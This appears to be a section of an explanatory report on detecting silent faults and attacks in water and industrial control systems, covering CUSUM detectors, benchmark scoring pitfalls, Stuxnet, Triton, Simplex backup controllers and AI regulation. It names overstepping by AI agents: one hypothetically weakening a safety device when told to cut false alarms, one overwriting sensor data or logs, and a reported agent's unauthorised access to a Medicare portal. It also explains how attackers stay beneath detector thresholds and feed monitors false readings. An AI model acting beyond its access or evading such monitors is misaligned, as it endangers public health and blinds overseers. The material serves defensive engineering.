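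Suppose the waterworks' metered water flows into a storage tank with a base of 288 square metres, and a gauge measures the level every minute. At 120 litres per second, the level rises by 2.5 centimetres a minute. The controller with the wrong gallon calculates a flow of 144 litres per second, so a model that uses the controller's figure predicts a rise of 3 centimetres. The residual stays at 0.5 centimetres. With *d* = 0.3 and a threshold of 5, *S* grows by 0.2 at each reading and passes the threshold after about 25 readings. A stateless test that tolerates differences of up to 1 centimetre would never detect the fault.

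If the tank has a base of 500 square metres, the same fault produces a residual of 0.29. That is just below the allowance, so *S* stays at zero and the alarm never sounds, however long the fault lasts.

The test can also catch slow drift if the model has the right inputs. When the chlorine sensor loses 1% of its sensitivity each week, the AI controller adds chlorine to make up for it, so the reading stays at 2.0 milligrams per litre. A model that predicts each reading from the previous one will not detect the drift, but one that calculates the chlorine level from the amount the pump delivers will predict a higher value every week. With an allowance of 0.3 milligrams per litre, *S* begins to grow after about 14 weeks, when the true level is 2.3.

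### False alarms and undetected damage

An attacker who knows the detector's settings can avoid setting off the alarm. In the tank example, once *S* is at the threshold, the attacker can still falsify each new reading by another 0.3 centimetres, which adds up to 18 centimetres an hour. A smaller allowance would slow the attacker down but cause more false alarms.

In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed judging detectors by this trade-off. For each setting, they measured the average time between false alarms and how far an undetected attacker could push the process per minute. They preferred the time between false alarms to a percentage because a percentage can make frequent false alarms seem rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes one decision per second would raise 86 false alarms a day.

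Researchers tried stateful and stateless tests for detecting attacks on a room-sized water-treatment plant. One stage adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. In one attack, the acid pump stayed on despite commands to switch off, yet reported that it was off. Only the stateful test detected this. The researchers then simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. When the detector used a linear model of the process, the attacker could push the pH below 5 unnoticed in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model extended this to more than five minutes, which gives an operator a little more time but doesn't stop the attack.

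The results for a water tank were better. The attacker tried to make the tank overflow by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. A stateful test prevented any spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, while a stateless test gave many more false alarms to achieve the same result. Urbina and colleagues consider 170 minutes tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank. The figure is also based on only about three alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

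For some systems, engineers can calculate the trade-off between false alarms and undetected damage in advance. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) derived CUSUM settings for a chosen false-alarm rate and an upper limit on the damage a class of attacks can do without raising an alarm. They demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor. The limit should also hold for accidental sensor faults of the same kind, because an accident is unlikely to do more harm than an attacker trying to do as much as possible. But the limit depends on an accurate model of the plant.

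### Results on the SWaT testbed

Many detectors learn normal behavior from past data instead of using equations. Researchers often test them on data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The data include normal operation and staged attacks.

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attack readings that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Many also use *point adjustment*, which credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags a single moment of it. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed how much this inflates the scores on SWaT:

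| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep learning) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN (deep learning) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| PCA (a simple statistical method) | 0.895 | 0.833 |

Random guessing beats every real detector under point adjustment because it hits each long attack at least once. When the scores are not adjusted, the simple method beats all the published deep-learning models in the comparison. Even these scores overstate performance, because Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing each alarm threshold on the test data. They also recommend that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark because they consider it flawed and unreliable.

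Replacing the score solves only part of the problem. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested newer scores on six other collections of data. A single run of random guesses did not get misleadingly good results on any of these scores, but random guesses did on some when the researcher reported only the best of several runs. On one score, the best of three runs looked competitive for a quarter of the data series.

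*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detectors trained on SWaT's normal data, without using point adjustment or choosing thresholds on the test data. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, and they missed between 14% and 42% of the attack readings. The published scores imply that the detector with the fewest misses also flagged about 1.5% of normal readings. At one reading per second, that is over 1,200 false alarms a day, although many would come in clusters that an operator could treat as single alarms.

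A high F1 score on SWaT can also hide how few alarms would be real in an ordinary plant, because about 12% of SWaT readings come from attacks, which are much rarer in ordinary operation. If one reading in 10,000 were anomalous, only about one in 170 of that detector's alarms would be real. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sensibly emphasises a low false-alarm rate in its evaluation.

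Ozbek's second experiment matters more for latent faults. The team added attack readings to the training data as if they were normal. Adding readings equal to 1% of the original data cut the F1 scores of four detectors by at least half, including the highest-scoring one, which fell from 0.881 to 0.440. The scores of PCA and three other simple methods fell by less than 0.07 in every condition the team tried.

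A latent fault could contaminate training data in the same way. If the waterworks' controller has used the imperial gallon for years, its records include an overdose on every hot afternoon, and a detector trained on them may learn to treat the overdoses as normal. A model calculated from the tank's dimensions avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from the records.

### Stuxnet and false readings

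All of these detectors fail if the faulty system controls the readings they receive. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the classic example. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing how fast they spun, while it fed the monitoring systems readings that looked normal. It also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controllers' programs.

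A CUSUM detector that receives a recording of normal operation calculates small residuals and raises no alarm. The detector therefore needs at least one measurement that the attacker can't change. In Urbina's experiment, the pump's signal falsely indicated that it was off, but the true readings from the pH sensor were inconsistent with that. At Natanz, a vibration sensor with its own wire and display might have revealed the changes in speed.

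An AI agent can cause the same problem without intending to deceive. Suppose the waterworks' agent tidies the database behind the operator's screen and fills a gap in the chlorine readings with the last known value. The detector would then compare its predictions with a number the agent inserted instead of a sensor reading.

The agent's logs need similar protection. If the agent can delete or rewrite them, a mistaken clean-up command can destroy the only evidence of an earlier error. The waterworks could send a copy of each entry to a separate computer that accepts new entries but no changes. It should also keep the entries long enough to investigate errors that are discovered late. An agent's unauthorised access to the Medicare portal in 2026 went undiscovered for at least a month.

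### A simple controller as a backup

Detection takes time, and a controller can do a lot of damage within minutes. *Runtime assurance* therefore restricts what a complex controller can do while it runs. The best-known design is Simplex, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides into four parts. A primary controller, which may be too complex to verify fully, normally runs the process. A monitor checks whether the process is about to violate a safety limit. A backup controller always has a safe command ready, and decision logic chooses which controller's command to use.

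The system must switch to the backup before the process reaches the safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which meet all the safety limits, from *recoverable* ones, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. At the waterworks, every chlorine level up to 4 milligrams per litre is admissible. If chlorine already in the pipes can raise the level by another 0.5 after the backup takes over, only levels up to 3.5 are recoverable. If the decision logic checks every 10 seconds and the level can rise by at most 0.02 milligrams per litre per second, it must switch at 3.3 to allow for a rise of 0.2 between checks.

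This design is attractive for AI because nobody has to understand the primary controller. Even if the controller were a neural network or contained a planted fault, the backup would still keep the chlorine below the limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes applying Simplex to learned controllers, points out that the backup doesn't have to work as well as the AI. It only has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the process safe.

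Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of a backup controller. In one of their two case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the backup and the decision logic run correctly, and the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the parts share one computer and that computer freezes, the backup stops as well. A dirty chlorine sensor would also give the decision logic a false reading, such as 2.0 milligrams when the real level is 4.

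Simplex also doesn't detect faults that stay within the limits. Using the wrong gallon puts 2.4 milligrams of chlorine in each litre of the town's water instead of 2.0, so the backup would never take over. A switch to the backup is evidence that something is wrong with the primary controller. Somebody has to investigate each switch, or the backup will hide the fault, as Microsoft's spare servers hid the early failures in its gateway.

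### Safety systems and the Triton attack

A safety system, such as the waterworks' separately wired chlorine sensor, goes further than Simplex because it can shut the process down by itself. It works the same way whether a programmer, an AI model or an attacker caused the controller's error.

The protection depends on real separation, as a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed. The attackers used a malicious program, later named Triton, to change the plant's Triconex safety controllers over its network. The controllers have a physical key that can block new programs, but someone had left it in the position that allows them.

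The attack was discovered because the attackers made a mistake that caused a mismatch between the programs on the safety controllers' redundant processors. The processors compare their programs, and when they detected the mismatch, they shut the plant down. The investigation that followed uncovered Triton. Without the mismatch, the attackers could have disabled the protection while the plant kept running normally, and nothing would have revealed the problem until an emergency. A safety device that no longer works is a particularly dangerous latent fault because the device may not be needed for years.

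Nothing indicates that AI played a part in the attack, but an AI agent with access to both the controller and the safety device would weaken the separation between them in a similar way. If told to reduce false alarms, it may raise the limits in both. The calculation in the section on testing, which multiplied a controller's failure rate by a shutdown device's, would then be invalid. Keeping the key in the locked position and testing regularly with real chlorinated water help protect against this and take little effort.

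### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance for operators states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

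The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Much of the other advice fits the methods in this section:

| Problem | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Faults in a new AI system | tests on separate equipment before any in the live plant |
| Wrong or drifting output | safe operating limits, anomaly detection and alternative sensors, including human senses |
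| AI performance below an agreed level | a return to conventional automation or manual control |
| Unclear responsibility for an action | logs in which the AI has its own identity, distinct from users and other machines |
| Hidden AI in purchased equipment | contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and let operators disable them |
| Failure of the AI system | steps for bypassing or replacing it in safety and incident plans |

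This advice is sound, but it leaves the hardest choices to operators, who must decide when to return to manual control and what rate of false alarms to accept. On false alarms, it tells them only to compare the number with how many real alarms they expect. Human approval also has limits. An engineer who approves 200 changes a night is unlikely to examine each one properly. CISA and its partners acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand.

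The agencies advise operators to keep updating AI models with new plant data to improve precision. If a latent fault is already affecting the plant, the new data will include its effects, and training on that data could make the fault harder to find. The guidance elsewhere stresses data quality and warns about poisoned data, so operators should check new data against an independent measurement before training on it.

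### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of this advice into law. Its high-risk category includes AI systems used as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The main duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

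From then on, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and suppliers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must design the systems so that people can oversee them, and operators must assign trained staff to do so. Operators must also monitor the systems and tell the supplier about serious incidents. The supplier must then report these to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within two days if they seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

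An AI controller that sets the chlorine dose would probably count as a safety component, because the act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers health. But the preamble gives narrower examples, such as systems that monitor water pressure, so a supplier might dispute that classification. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, equipment already in use when the rules take effect is mostly exempt until someone changes its design significantly.

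The duties would catch only some silent failures. Six months of logs would have covered the period from Microsoft's July change to its November outage, but they wouldn't cover the start of the chlorine sensor's drift, which takes 69 weeks to reach the limit. The reporting deadline begins only when the supplier becomes aware of an incident, so a failure that nobody notices never has to be reported. A day-long outage followed by full recovery may not count as "irreversible", although it could still require a report if people were seriously harmed.

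The act also leaves out most AI-written code. An ordinary controller program written by a language model isn't itself an AI system, so these logging duties don't apply to it. The waterworks would have to keep records of an AI that sets the dose, but not of whether an AI wrote the conversion routine.

### Whether incident reports mention AI

To find out how often AI contributes to failures, someone has to record its part in each one. Existing reports are poorly suited to this. Under DORA, the EU's rules for the financial sector, a firm that reports a major incident chooses from broad causes: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error or an external event. If an AI agent deleted a bank's customer records, the bank might report a system failure because software carried out the deletion, or human error because an engineer gave the agent too much access.

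The Amazon outage in which an engineer followed an AI tool's outdated advice is even harder to classify, because reporting it as "human error" would be correct but incomplete. Giving an AI its own identity in the logs, as the agencies recommend, would help identify actions the AI takes directly, but not those a person takes on its advice.

Investigators can also have trouble telling whether AI wrote the code that failed, since the developer may have left and the project's history may list only a human author. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they contain mostly failures that someone has noticed and linked to AI. A low count could mean that AI rarely causes failures, or that investigators rarely check whether it was involved.

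A few extra questions would make the reports more useful. Investigators could record whether AI wrote the faulty code, recommended the action or carried it out, and which model and version it was. They should also give the dates when the fault entered the system and when someone noticed it, to show how long such faults stay hidden. Each question about AI needs "unknown" as an option. Otherwise an investigator who can't tell will probably choose "no", and the statistics will omit AI's part in the failure.
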